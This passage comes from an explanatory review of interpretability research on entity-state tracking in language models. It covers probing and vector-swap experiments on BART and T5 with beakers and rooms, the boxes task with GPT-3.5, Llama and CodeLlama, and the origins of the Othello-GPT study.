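Li, Nye and Andreas conclude that the code is linear in the space of sentence embeddings but nonlinear in terms of features such as colour and amount. At least part of the drop may have a simpler cause. If the first beaker has not changed, the sentence "the first beaker has 2 green" repeats the opening description word for word. The same encoder is likely to produce similar vectors for both, which makes it easy for the probe to answer "same as at the start". With the list of numbers, the probe has to learn this match from the training examples. It scored 45.7 percent, well below the 62.7 percent it could have reached by always giving the initial contents, so it failed to decode even many unchanged beakers.

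Lexical overlap of this kind can't fully explain the results. In Alchemy, it favours the initial contents, but the main probe did better than the "no change" baseline. In TextWorld, Li, Nye and Andreas found that only about half of the player's actions share any words with the propositions they affect. "You close the chest" shares words with the proposition that the chest is closed, but it also falsifies the proposition that the chest is open.

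In the second experiment, they replaced the linear probe with a complete BART decoder trained to write out the final situation from the encoder's output. It recovered 53.5 percent of whole Alchemy situations, compared with 7.55 percent for the linear probe. It recovered none when the encoder was a random network. The researchers took this as a sign that the encoder stores some information about the beakers nonlinearly.

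However, the comparison also changes the probe's input. The linear probe receives one average of eight vectors for each beaker, while a BART decoder can use the vectors of the entire text, including the instructions, and has several layers to combine them. The decoder could therefore compute part of the final situation itself from information about the initial contents and the later changes. Hewitt and Liang raised this objection to powerful probes, and the random-network baseline only partly answers it. When a decoder is trained on only a few thousand examples, extracting a text's wording will be much harder from random activations than from those of a trained encoder.

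The decoder's score shows that BART's activations contain far more information about the beakers than the linear probe could extract, but not whether the encoder had already combined it into a final state for each beaker. To test for a nonlinear code, the researchers could have trained a probe with a hidden layer on the same average of eight vectors that they gave the linear probe. Li, Hopkins and colleagues later made this kind of comparison with Othello-GPT, training linear and nonlinear probes on the same activations.

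## Where the text model keeps entity states, and what happens when they are replaced

The probe's accuracy shows that the activations of BART and T5 contain some information about the beakers and rooms, but not which vectors hold it or whether the decoder uses it to write the next sentence. To find out which vectors hold the information, Li, Nye and Andreas trained probes on the vectors of the wrong beaker or object and measured how far accuracy fell. To test whether the decoder uses it, they replaced the vectors for one beaker with vectors from a text in which that beaker is emptied, and checked whether the model stopped using that beaker.

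### Probing the wrong beaker

The main probe used the average of eight vectors, one for each token in a beaker's opening description. In "the fourth beaker has 2 red," these tokens are "the", "fourth", "be", "aker", "has", "2", "red" and the comma. Li, Nye and Andreas also trained a separate probe on each token's vector. They varied which beaker the probe was asked about, so a probe might have to predict the final contents of the third beaker from the vector for "has" in the description of the fourth.

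Accuracy was highest for tokens that described the right beaker, especially the colour word. For tokens that described any other beaker, accuracy was barely above 32.4 percent, the score for always guessing the most common final contents.

This comparison works as a control because both kinds of probe have the same design and are trained on the same answers. If a probe could learn the task without using the activations, or if every vector held the contents of all seven beakers, it would hardly matter which beaker the vectors came from. Li, Nye and Andreas compare their test, which pairs real labels with vectors from the wrong beaker, to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which kept the model's vectors but gave the probe random labels.

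The result is weaker evidence about changes to the beakers. The description of a beaker states its initial contents, and 62.7 percent of beakers still have those contents at the end. Probes on the wrong beaker scored far below that figure, so they mostly failed to decode even the initial contents. Much of the accuracy at the colour word could therefore come from the colour itself. Separate scores for beakers whose contents had changed would show where the encoder records the effect of an instruction, but the paper doesn't report them.

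The colour word may also matter because people often identify a beaker by its colour, as in "the last red beaker", which could lead the encoder to connect the instruction with that word. When the instructions were artificial and had fixed wording, BART still kept the information within the correct beaker's description, but spread it over more tokens, including those that name the beaker.

### Probing the wrong object

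For TextWorld, Li, Nye and Andreas randomly paired each object with another. A probe might then have to use the mentions of an old key to predict whether the chest was open. They tested only cases in which both objects appeared in the transcript, and re-evaluated the main probe on those cases. The scores are in percent.

| Vectors come from | BART, Entity EM | BART, State EM | T5, Entity EM | T5, State EM |
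|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right object | 91.3 | 50.2 | 94.6 | 53.8 |
| Another object | 88.9 | 50.2 | 93.2 | 50.4 |

Using the wrong object lowered scores by about 1 to 3 points, and did not lower BART's State EM. Li, Nye and Andreas conclude that an entity's state is "roughly" local to its mentions, to a degree that depends on the data and the model. Even this seems to overstate how local the state is in TextWorld.

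One reason for the small difference may be that many facts are the same in every game, as Kim and Schuster found. The probe's score for a proposition *φ* and a vector *v* is embed(*φ*)ᵀ*Wv* + *b*. If *m* is the average of all the vectors and *d* is the difference between *v* and that average, the score becomes

embed(*φ*)ᵀ*Wm* + embed(*φ*)ᵀ*Wd* + *b*.

The first term depends only on the proposition. Training can set it to favour the proposition's usual answer, whichever object *v* comes from.

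However, fixed facts can hardly explain the whole result. Always giving the most common answer got only 1.8 percent of situations completely right on the full test set, while the probes on the wrong object got about 50 percent on a somewhat different set of cases. The encoder probably spreads information about the scene over many tokens, which is easy for a bidirectional encoder, so the vectors for the key also reflect the state of the chest.

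A high score on a control task normally suggests that the probe learned the task by itself, assuming that the vectors can't contain the information the task asks for. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after its own prompt-based probe reached 74.48 percent on random part-of-speech labels. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The assumption is even weaker in TextWorld, because the key and the chest belong to the same situation. The small difference therefore doesn't prove that the probe learned the task by itself, but it leaves little evidence that the encoder stores the chest's state specifically at the word "chest".

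Two more comparisons support the idea that information is spread unevenly. Probing only the last mention of each object worked best. For T5, it gave a State EM of 58.6 percent, compared with 53.8 percent for the average of all mentions and 51.5 percent for the first mention. For BART, the last mention gave correct values for all properties, such as open or locked, in 96.5 percent of situations, compared with 88.5 percent for the first. The last mention is often in or near the sentence that changes the object, so the encoder has to carry the information across less text.

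Li, Nye and Andreas also tried to decode relations between two things, such as the key being in the chest, from the mentions of only one of them. T5's probe got all relations right in 55.5 percent of situations, slightly more than the 54.4 percent it reached with mentions of both. The score for BART's probe fell from 49.6 to 41.4 percent, still well above the 21.9 percent for a random network.

### Replacing one vector to test an algorithm

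Li, Nye and Andreas took the idea for their intervention from an experiment on logical inference. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) studied BERT, another text model with a bidirectional encoder. The model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. For example, "The children are holding flowers" implies "The children are holding plants." If both sentences contain "not", the implication is reversed.

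A simple algorithm solves this task. It determines which of the two words is more general, stores the answer in a variable *r*, and reverses it if the sentences contain "not". If BERT works like this, one of its vectors should play the role of *r*. Geiger, Richardson and Potts tested this with an interchange intervention:

1. They ran BERT on two examples, *i* and *j*, and recorded the vector at the same location *L* in both runs.
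2. They ran *i* again, but replaced its vector at *L* with the one from *j*.
3. They compared the output with what the algorithm gives for *i* when *r* has its value from *j*. The answer should flip if the two values of *r* differ and stay the same if they don't.

Geiger and colleagues chose one promising location out of 36 and tried every pair of the 2,678 examples there, about 7 million swaps. The largest group they found in which BERT matched the algorithm on every pair contained 98 examples. Random effects would almost never produce a group larger than 20. But those 98 examples make up less than 4 percent of the data and involve only 13 of the 69 more specific words in the data set. They therefore claim only that BERT partially embeds the algorithm. They add that their search could have missed larger groups, and that BERT might store the relation in different places for different examples.

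### Emptying a beaker by copying its vectors

The beaker experiment tests a simpler prediction, that the model will avoid a beaker once that beaker's vectors are replaced with vectors from a text in which it is empty. The experiment has four steps.

1. The researchers wrote two texts with the same opening description. Text 1 then drains all the liquid from the first beaker, and text 2 drains all the liquid from the second.
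2. The encoder processed each text separately. The opening words are identical, but their vectors can differ because the encoder also has access to the later instruction.
3. The researchers took the vectors of text 1 and replaced only those for the second beaker's opening description with the vectors from text 2. The vectors of the instruction to drain the first beaker stayed in place.
4. The decoder wrote the next instruction from this mixture, and a program checked whether it was consistent with both beakers being empty.

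No actual text produced the mixture, and it contains no instruction to drain the second beaker. Only the copied vectors could have given the decoder the information that this beaker was empty.

Li, Nye and Andreas used artificial text with fixed wording so that a program could do the checking without working out which beaker a person's instruction refers to. They also fine-tuned the models on such text. According to the paper, the check rejects any draining, pouring or mixing that involves an empty beaker, even though pouring liquid into an empty beaker is physically possible.

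The table gives the percentage of generated instructions that were consistent with the named beakers being empty.

| Model and vectors | Both beakers | First beaker | Second beaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, text 1 | 20.4 | 96.2 | 21.6 |
| BART, text 2 | 16.1 | 24.1 | 87.7 |
| BART, mixture | 57.7 | 86.7 | 64.8 |
| T5, text 1 | 37.9 | 93.0 | 40.8 |
| T5, text 2 | 29.1 | 37.9 | 87.2 |
| T5, mixture | 75.4 | 86.8 | 84.5 |

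Changing a single beaker's description raised the share of instructions consistent with both beakers being empty to 57.7 percent for BART and 75.4 percent for T5, far above the share for either original text.

In the last column, where the text itself drained the second beaker, 87.2 percent of T5's instructions were consistent with that. The swap raised the share from 40.8 to 84.5 percent, which is 94 percent of the way to that level. For BART, the swap went 65 percent of the way. BART's decoder may rely more on other vectors in the mixture, which still come from a text in which the second beaker is full.

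The low starting values are puzzling. After text 1, at least three quarters of BART's instructions involved the second beaker. If the artificial texts had seven beakers like the original ones, a random choice would avoid any particular beaker most of the time. The paper doesn't explain this preference, which left a lot of room for the swap to raise the starting values.

### What else the copied vectors contain

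The swap shows that the copied vectors influence the output. It doesn't show which information in them is responsible, because it replaces everything they contain, and the experiment never uses the probe. A more selective method changes only the part of a vector that a probe uses. For a linear probe with a single direction *w*, researchers can remove that part by computing

*h′* = *h* − ((*w* · *h*) / (*w* · *w*)) *w*.

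Suppose a beaker's vector is (3, 4) and the probe uses only the first number, so *w* is (1, 0). The edit changes the vector to (0, 4), which removes the information the probe uses to predict whether the beaker is full. Copying a vector from another text might give (−3, 9) instead. A change in the output after the edit must come from the first number, whereas a change after copying could come from either number.

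The eight copied vectors could encode more than the fact that the beaker is empty. They may encode that an instruction has just mentioned the beaker, in which case a model that avoids recently mentioned beakers would pass the test. They may also encode that the first beaker is still full, as it is in text 2. This could explain why BART's consistency with the first beaker being empty fell from 96.2 to 86.7 percent, although a model that avoids the second beaker also has more chances to choose the first.

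Further swaps could separate these explanations. If the researchers copied in vectors from a text that drains only part of the second beaker, the model should keep using that beaker. If they replaced an empty beaker's vectors with those of a full one, the model should start using the empty beaker again. A model that stops using a beaker only because its vectors have become unusual would fail this second test. Millière and Buckner report that the intervention gave negative results on a network with random weights, but Li, Nye and Andreas describe a comparison with such a network only for the probe.

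Swapping has an advantage over editing along a probe's direction because the copied vectors come from an ordinary run of the encoder. Each beaker's description is therefore realistic in itself, even if the combination is new. An edited vector may be unlike anything the decoder received in training. Li, Hopkins and colleagues later accepted this risk when they used a probe to guide their changes to Othello-GPT's activations.

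The model's answer may also not depend on information that a probe can decode at a given location. Tang and colleagues gave CodeLlama-13B instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and their probes could decode the removal both at the word "jar" and at the box number. They then erased the information each probe used, one layer at a time. Erasing it at "jar" in the early layers made the model list the jar among the box's contents again, but erasing it at the box number did not. A map of probe accuracy, like the one for the beaker descriptions, is therefore only a guide to where an intervention might work.

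### Simple worlds and unexplained errors

Li, Nye and Andreas state that their intervention explains the relation between the representations and the model's behaviour "in only a very general sense". The intervention tests only one kind of change, draining a beaker completely, which seems to be one of the easier ones. In their analysis of texts written by people, BART's probe was wrong on 25.3 percent of beakers when the instructions involved draining, 31.4 percent when they involved pouring and 33.3 percent when they involved mixing. These rates differ partly because draining is more common in short sequences. The intervention provides no evidence that the models can represent a beaker with a new amount or a new mixture.

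The researchers also acknowledge that their worlds contain only a handful of objects, far fewer than Bender and Koller's coconut catapult would require, and that the decoded states are often wrong even there. They leave open whether errors in these states cause the errors in the model's text. They suggest, for instance, that the decoder may be too cautious, because the probe too often classifies beakers as empty and the model cannot act on an empty beaker. Testing this would require checking whether the model's next instruction avoids the beakers that the probe wrongly classifies as empty for the same text.

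## Asking text models directly for entity states

When a probe gives the wrong contents for a beaker, the error may come from the model or the probe. Two follow-ups to Li, Nye and Andreas's work avoided this problem by having the model describe the state in words. Toshniwal and colleagues trained BART to state the contents of the beakers on request, and Kim and Schuster had language models complete sentences such as "Box 2 contains".

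### Adding the beakers' contents to the training text

In chess, the RAP method added piece types to some training moves so that researchers could prompt the model for a piece's location. *Baked-in State Probing* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to Alchemy by adding descriptions of the beakers to some of the training text. The experiment also appears in Toshniwal's thesis, *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*.

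They fine-tuned BART on the same texts as Li, Nye and Andreas. The encoder receives the opening description and the first one to four instructions. What the decoder learns to write depends on the version:

- Baseline: the next instruction.
- Multitask: either the next instruction or a description of what all seven beakers now contain, which opens with a special marker.
- Randomly added state (RAS): the next instruction, which in a random share *p* of cases follows the marker and the description.

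In practice, multitask training doesn't alternate between its two tasks. It calculates the loss for both and adds them with weights:

*L* = *p* · *L*(description) + (1 − *p*) · *L*(next instruction).

After training, the researchers start the decoder's output with the marker to prompt the model to describe the beakers. They calculate the probability of each of the 210 possible contents of a beaker and take the most probable as the model's answer. All scores in the table except perplexity are percentages. The baseline's Entity EM and State EM come from the linear probe of Li, Nye and Andreas.

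| Version | Entity EM | State EM | Perplexity | Valid next instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0 | 7.6 | 2.98 | 48 |
| Multitask | 92.2 | 57.8 | 2.91 | 70 |
| RAS | 90.1 | 49.3 | 2.91 | 74 |

The multitask version's 50-point gain in State EM over the linear probe is partly due to the change of method. Li, Nye and Andreas had also trained a full BART decoder to write out the final situation from the encoder's output, and it recovered 53.5 percent of situations. Multitask training scored only about 4 points higher than that decoder, and RAS scored lower than it. Most of the gain over the linear probe may come from training a decoder on correct descriptions rather than from any change in what the encoder stores.

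The Entity EM of 92.2 percent is more informative. A program that always chose correctly between "same as at the start" and "empty" would reach 87.6 percent on these beakers. To reach 92.2 percent, the multitask version must have been right on at least 37 percent of the beakers that ended up with new, non-empty contents, compared with 3.1 percent for the linear probe. A model of BART's size can evidently learn to calculate the results of some pours and mixtures when its training text states those results.

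The gain in language modelling was small. Perplexity fell from 2.98 to 2.91, which is a drop of about 2 percent in the average loss. Toshniwal and colleagues therefore also tested whether the model's preferred next instruction was possible. "Throw out the orange beaker", for instance, requires an orange beaker. For each of 100 texts, the model ranked 100 candidate instructions, and the researchers checked the top one. Random choice would give a valid instruction 45.6 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so the baseline's 48 percent is no better than chance. The researchers conclude that a model trained only on the instructions either doesn't capture the state of the beakers or doesn't use it.

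With only 100 texts, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the test could miss a modest ability, and the 4-point difference between RAS and multitask training is not evidence that RAS is better. The chance-level score is hard to reconcile with the intervention by Li, Nye and Andreas, where 96.2 percent of BART's instructions were consistent with the first beaker being empty after the text had drained it. That experiment used fixed wording and a single, recently drained beaker, so the model may be able to use the fact that one beaker is empty and still fail when it needs the contents of the others.

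Like RAP, the method shows what a model can learn from labels, which may be more than it would learn from the text alone. It also requires researchers to know the true state and to decide before training what to ask. Most real texts have no such labels, so Toshniwal's thesis instead uses the output of a program that predicts which phrases refer to the same person or thing. After fine-tuning on text with these predictions added, GPT-2 correctly predicted the last word of 61.3 percent of passages in a standard test, compared with 59.1 percent after fine-tuning on the plain text.

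### Objections to the beaker and room experiments

Kim and Schuster criticised the trivial cases in Alchemy and the fixed facts in TextWorld. They also criticised the intervention by Li, Nye and Andreas, because the copied vectors always came from a text in which the beaker was drained completely. The word "drain" alone could have changed those vectors, even if the encoder hadn't calculated what was left. They wanted the experiment repeated with instructions that don't reveal the result.

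Several points count in favour of the original work. Li, Nye and Andreas themselves reported how well a "no change" baseline did. The reanalysis covers their linear probe but not the decoder that recovered over half of all situations. Kim and Schuster also acknowledge that Alchemy tests more than tracking, since a model must also add amounts and know, for example, that red and green liquid make brown. Some failures on the hard beakers may therefore come from errors in arithmetic or colour mixing.

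### Seven boxes and up to twelve operations

Kim and Schuster designed their own test so that a model could not guess the answer from what usually happens in the world, from a single word such as "drain", from wording it had already seen in the examples, or by inserting new names into an old answer.

Each text describes seven boxes that hold up to three objects each, such as a book, a rock or a brain. Twelve random operations follow. Each puts an object into a box, removes one or moves one to another box. The researchers generated 2,200 such scenarios and asked about every box before the first operation and after each one, for a total of 7 × 13 = 91 questions per scenario.

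Suppose Box 1 contains a book and Box 2 contains an apple. The book is then moved into Box 2, and a bell is put into Box 4. The correct completion of "Box 2 contains" is the apple and the book, in either order. An answer that omits an object or adds one counts as wrong.

Kim and Schuster report accuracy separately for each number of operations that affected the box in question. In the example that number is one, because the bell doesn't affect Box 2. Questions about boxes affected by more operations are harder but rare, since an operation changes at most two of the seven boxes, so an overall average would mostly reflect the easier questions.

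*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) later illustrated the problem with figures for Llama 7B. The model answered 97.9 percent of questions correctly when no operation had affected the box, but only 4.3 percent when one had, and its overall accuracy was 28.7 percent. A version with extra training in arithmetic did slightly better on affected boxes, at 5.9 percent, but had a lower overall accuracy of 27.6 percent.

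The random baseline picks zero to three objects from those mentioned in the same clause as the box. For Box 2 in the example, the candidates are the apple and the book. This baseline is much harder to beat than a random choice from all the objects in the text. A model that scores above it must do more than associate a box with the objects mentioned near it.

### Which models passed

Kim and Schuster first tested models without fine-tuning, using a prompt with two worked examples. The models were OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, its successor GPT-3.5, and two sizes of Flan-T5, a version of T5 further trained on many tasks. When a box's final contents differed from its initial ones, only GPT-3.5 consistently beat the random baseline. After seven operations on a box, GPT-3.5 gave the full contents correctly in more than a quarter of cases. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description.

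GPT-3.5 also did well when the worked examples used different wording and objects from the test. For instance, an example might describe a toy in "Container A", while the test described a car in "Box 1". Performance dropped only slightly, and only after more than two operations on a box, so the model was not just copying a pattern from the examples.

GPT-3.5 had more trouble with operations that depend on the current state. One such operation, "Move contents of Box N to Box M", doesn't name the objects. Another variant referred to "the brain" without saying whether it meant the big or the small one, because the box held only one of them. GPT-3.5 did better than the random baseline on both, but its lead shrank quickly as the number of operations grew.

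GPT-3.5 differed from GPT-3 in two known ways. OpenAI had trained it on large amounts of code and then adjusted it using human feedback. To separate the effects of these changes, Kim and Schuster compared six models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The three models trained on code outperformed the three that weren't, and one of the code-trained models had no training on human feedback. This suggested that code training explained the improvement, although OpenAI had revealed too little about the models to rule out other differences.

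Kim and Schuster also fine-tuned the base version of T5, the better of the two models in the probing study, on the boxes task. It became almost perfect on new scenarios of the same kind. A T5 model without pretraining learned little and nearly always answered that the box was empty. When the fine-tuning texts contained at most two operations, the pretrained model still got more than 45 percent of the longer cases right. But when the wording also changed between training and test, it no longer beat the random baseline.

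So a model that repeats the opening description when prompted can learn to do much better when fine-tuned on the task. The earlier failures don't show that T5's architecture can't track objects, but T5 may have learned to do so during fine-tuning rather than from ordinary text.

### More training on code, mathematics or chat

Kim and colleagues tested whether training on code explains models' ability to track entities, using models whose training is better documented. They compared Llama 2, DeepSeek and Gemma with versions trained further on code. All the models answered the same questions about the contents of boxes, and the researchers forced the output into a fixed format because smaller models often left out boxes.

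| Base model | Additional code, where reported | Effect on boxes that operations had affected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13B and 70B | 500 billion tokens | Consistent improvement |
| DeepSeek, 7B | 2 trillion tokens | Consistent improvement |
| Llama 2, 7B | 500 billion tokens | Small gain at one operation, but not above the random baseline |
| Gemma, 8B | Not given | Small gain at one and two operations; no better than the random baseline beyond that |

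The benefit seems to depend on both the size of the model and the amount of code. Kim and Schuster had suggested that code provides a stronger training signal for tracking than ordinary text because programmers must keep track of variables' values to write correct code. Neither study tested this explanation.

Additional training on mathematics, which could plausibly also give models practice in tracking states, helped little. A 34-billion-parameter code model answered 45.5 percent of the non-trivial questions correctly, and its version with added mathematics training answered 47.9 percent. Chat training helped the base models more than the code models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama with both code and chat training scored highest, at 64.9 percent.

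The code versions also had more training overall than their base models, and the study includes no model trained on the same amount of additional ordinary text for comparison. The mathematics models are only a partial substitute, since some of them had far less additional data.

### Step-by-step updates or an answer on demand

A causal model could pass the boxes test by updating a record of all seven boxes as it processes each operation. It could also collect information about a box from the text only after that box is named in the question. Tang and colleagues, including Kim and Schuster, looked for signs of both methods in the activations of CodeLlama-13B.

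The study's linear probes, applied at the last token before the answer, decoded the contents of the named box well. They decoded the locations of objects in general poorly, though still better than guessing. Other probes easily decoded which objects the text had mentioned. The model therefore had information about the other objects, but the probe results gave little evidence that it had sorted them by box.

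Tang and colleagues concluded that the model combines the relevant operations in parallel, rather than applying them one after another in successive layers at the last token. If it applied them in sequence, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to decode in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones, but the team found no such order.

Research on toy models had found something closer to genuine updating. According to Tang and colleagues, Merrill and colleagues (2024) and Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) used simplified artificial languages to study how many layers or tokens a transformer needs to track a given number of changes. Li, Guo and Andreas found that models trained to track a series of reorderings combined them across layers. Drożdż and Heilbron identify this method as an associative scan. Because two reorderings combine into another reordering, a network can combine neighbouring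 pairs first, then pairs of pairs, so that eight changes take three rounds instead of eight.

Tang and colleagues suspect that the texts explain the difference. The operations in these texts name every object they affect, so a model can find the answer by retrieving names and has little need to calculate intermediate states. "Move contents of Box N to Box M" would block this shortcut, because a model must first work out what Box N contains. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) uses only moves of this kind, with 32 operations per text, to require a longer chain of calculation. The finding about CodeLlama may not hold for such texts. Failed linear probes also don't rule out a nonlinear record of the boxes.

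The result also doesn't directly contradict Li, Nye and Andreas, because their bidirectional encoders can record an operation's effect in a beaker's opening description, which a causal model like CodeLlama can't do.

### When removing an object removes it everywhere

Tang and colleagues found that the models handle a removal by marking the object's name, which makes them less likely to output that name for any box. The original boxes task can't reveal this method because each object exists only once, so after the only jar is removed, suppressing "jar" for every box gives the right answer.

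The researchers wrote 300 examples of each of three kinds of text that they expected the model to get wrong. The table shows the percentage of examples in which the model wrongly left out the object. The last two columns show how often it named the object after all when the researchers erased the removal mark at the best single layer.

| Text | CodeLlama-13B, errors | Llama-3.1-70B, errors | CodeLlama-13B, repaired | Llama-3.1-70B, repaired |
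|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a hat from Box 0, although the hat is in Box 3 | 84 | 49 | 66 | 59 |
| Removes a pill from Box 0, while another is in Box 3 | 56 | 27 | 73 | 74 |
| Removes a peach from Box 1, then puts it into Box 0 | 62 | 1 | 24 | 50 |

The hat text is the weakest evidence because it describes an impossible operation. A reader might assume that the writer got the box number wrong and that the hat is gone. The other two texts have clear answers, and CodeLlama still failed more than half the time. The larger model made almost no errors on the peach text, so its 50 percent repair rate on that text is based on only about three cases.

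These errors make a good score on the boxes task weaker evidence of state tracking. Kim and Schuster designed the task to exclude shortcuts, and a model can't succeed by copying the initial state, but it can still answer many questions correctly without keeping track of which box an object was removed from.

### Short stories and much smaller models

Kim and colleagues had found robust tracking only in models with at least 7 billion parameters and extensive training on code. Drożdż and Heilbron reported in August 2026 that a model with 410 million parameters could do as well as people. They replaced the boxes with short stories about someone tidying a room, such as a woman who puts a postcard in a drawer, finds a letter there and moves both elsewhere. The stories came from templates and had five levels of difficulty, with up to four objects and four places.

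The main test of small models compared the probabilities they gave to two continuations. In one, the character later picks up the object from its correct location, and in the other, from a wrong one. A model passed if it gave the correct continuation a higher probability. Guessing would score 50 percent. The Pythia models, which come in many sizes with the same design, rose from 53.5 percent at 70 million parameters to 89.6 percent at 12 billion. People scored 79.3 percent on a similar choice.

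Accuracy stayed within 3 points when the researchers replaced ordinary words such as "key" with invented ones such as "kel", or with the names of unlikely objects such as "volcano". The models were therefore not relying on where objects are usually kept.

The comparison with people favours the models in one respect. Participants had at most 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to answer, while a transformer has access to every word of the text when it answers. Kim and Schuster had argued that a fair comparison would let people reread the text, and reported having no trouble with the boxes under that condition. However, Drożdż and Heilbron excluded participants who scored below 50 percent, which raised the human average.

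The two tasks also differ in that Drożdż and Heilbron ask where an object is, whereas Kim and Schuster ask for everything in a box. In the example stories, the last mention of an object always comes with its new location, so a model can answer by finding that passage. To list the contents of a box, it may have to combine the opening description with several operations and leave out objects that have since moved. Choosing between two continuations is also much easier than producing a complete list.

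Accuracy on the same stories also depends on how the model has to answer. The Pythia models did no better than chance when they had to write the location themselves. In OLMo 2, another family of openly documented models, training to follow instructions raised accuracy on written answers by up to 52 points but didn't improve the choice between continuations. Some failures on the boxes task may therefore reflect difficulty in giving the answer, but this can't explain why models repeated the initial contents correctly and failed when the contents changed.

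Drożdż and Heilbron suggest that training on code may help models with the program-like format of the boxes task more than with tracking itself. Their experiment can't settle this, because both Pythia and OLMo 2 were trained partly on code. Testing whether ordinary text is enough to learn tracking would require comparing models that differ only in whether their training data included code.

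## What Othello-GPT took from the earlier work and what it changed

Othello-GPT combines the setting of the chess study with the methods of the text study. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained the model only on lists of moves, then probed its activations and changed them while it ran. The model is a causal transformer with 8 layers and 512-dimensional hidden states. Like the chess models, it started from random weights.

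Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board that starts with discs on the four centre squares. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. All trapped discs then change colour. In the training data, each move is a single token for the square played, so the vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each initially empty square.

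### The sources that Li and colleagues name

Li and colleagues call the chess study by Toshniwal and colleagues "a major motivation" for their research. They note that the study did not examine what form an internal representation of the board might take, and they make this the focus of their own paper. They say in one place only that the chess model appears to track the board state, but in another that the study provides strong evidence that transformers build an internal representation of the board. The second claim is too strong, because a model could also answer the chess prompts by searching the list of moves.

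The Othello paper describes the study of beakers and rooms more cautiously, saying that Li, Nye and Andreas found information about the situation "at least weakly encoded" in the activations. Both studies train probes first and then intervene, but the Othello paper doesn't credit the earlier study with this plan, so any closer influence is a guess. It cites Belinkov's review for the advice to test causes, and relates its way of changing activations to older methods for steering text generators.

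Two of their other sources are about colour and direction. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether models trained only on text represent colour words in a way that reflects how people see colours. They compared the models' vectors for 18 common colour words with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distance corresponds to perceived difference.

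They first tested whether pairs of colours that are more similar in CIELAB also have more similar vectors. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, reached 0.26 at the best layer of BERT. They then used a linear map to predict CIELAB positions from the vectors. Its selectivity, the share of variance it explained minus the share it explained after they shuffled the colours, reached 0.76.

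Much simpler methods came close. FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, reached 0.23 and 0.72 on the two tests, and counts of neighbouring words reached 0.17 and 0.72. Li and colleagues describe the study as evidence of a "faithful representation of 3D color space" in BERT, which seems to overstate the result. The experiment also involves no state tracking, since the colour that "red" refers to doesn't change within a text.

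*Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) tested models through prompts instead of examining their activations. Each prompt contained small grids of zeros with a single 1, each labeled with the word for the 1's position, such as "north" or "east". The model had to name a direction missing from the examples, such as "south". GPT-3 was right 30 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for a random choice among the eight directions. None of the GPT-2 models exceeded 14 percent.

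GPT-3 might have seen similar grids on the web, so Patel and Pavlick rotated all the directions by the same angle. "North" could then mean right and "south" left. GPT-3's accuracy hardly changed (29 percent), but it fell to 8 percent when they assigned the words at random. GPT-3 seems to have used the relations between the words, which rotation preserves.

Li and colleagues also mention AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. Unlike Othello-GPT, AlphaZero has built-in knowledge of the board and the rules, so finding the board in its activations would be unsurprising. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) instead looked for concepts that human players use. Their probes recovered many of these concepts reliably, though often incompletely. They presented the results in "what-when-where plots", which show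 how accurately a probe recovers a concept at each stage of training and in each layer. Li and colleagues adapted this format for Othello-GPT, replacing the stage of training with the number of hidden units in the probe.

### A simpler game, played at random

Li and colleagues chose Othello because it has simpler rules than chess but still far too many possible games to memorise. However, an ordinary chess move changes two squares, while an Othello move can flip discs in up to eight directions. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, considers the Othello board much harder to calculate for this reason.

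Othello also rules out the chess shortcut of searching the move list for the last move to a square and tracing the piece back. Each square appears in the list at most once, when a player puts a disc on it, and the list doesn't record later changes of colour. A search can therefore show whether a square is occupied, but not the disc's current colour. Li and colleagues don't give this as a reason for choosing Othello, but it makes the game a stricter test of state tracking than its simple rules suggest.

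One version of Othello-GPT trained on human championship games and another on games of random legal moves. The human version used about 112,000 games, 80 percent of a collection of 140,526, and the random version used 20 million. The model's top choice of move was illegal 5.17 percent of the time after training on human games and 0.01 percent after training on random ones.

Training on random games avoids a problem that complicated the chess results. Training on human games does little to teach a model to rank a pointless legal move above an illegal one, whereas a model trained on random games can predict well only if it gives some probability to every legal move. Li and colleagues describe their two data sets as a choice between quality and quantity and don't link them to this problem, so the connection is an inference.

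The two error rates don't isolate the effect of the random moves, because the random set is also about 178 times as large. A third version of Othello-GPT, trained on 112,000 random games, would have separated this effect from that of dataset size.

To test whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another version without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. When tested on games that do open with C5, it chose an illegal move only 0.02 percent of the time. Some positions in those games may have occurred in training after a different order of moves. But the model receives only a list of moves, so it would have to work out the position from that list before it could recognise it.

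### One vector for 64 squares

Toshniwal and colleagues could avoid probes because the first half of a chess move in UCI notation, the starting square, can be used to prompt the model about a particular piece. An Othello move is a single token, so it can't be split to make a prompt. Li and colleagues don't discuss this difference, but it leaves few ways to query the model about a particular square.

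The Othello-GPT probes use the activation vector at the most recent move, taken from one layer, to predict whether a square is empty or holds a black or white disc. In the beaker study, the probe for a beaker used the eight vectors from that beaker's own description. In Othello-GPT, predictions for all 64 squares use the same 512-number vector. Because the model is causal, only the vector at the latest move can reflect the whole game so far.

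The table gives the share of squares, in percent, that each type of probe got wrong at its best layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on human games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
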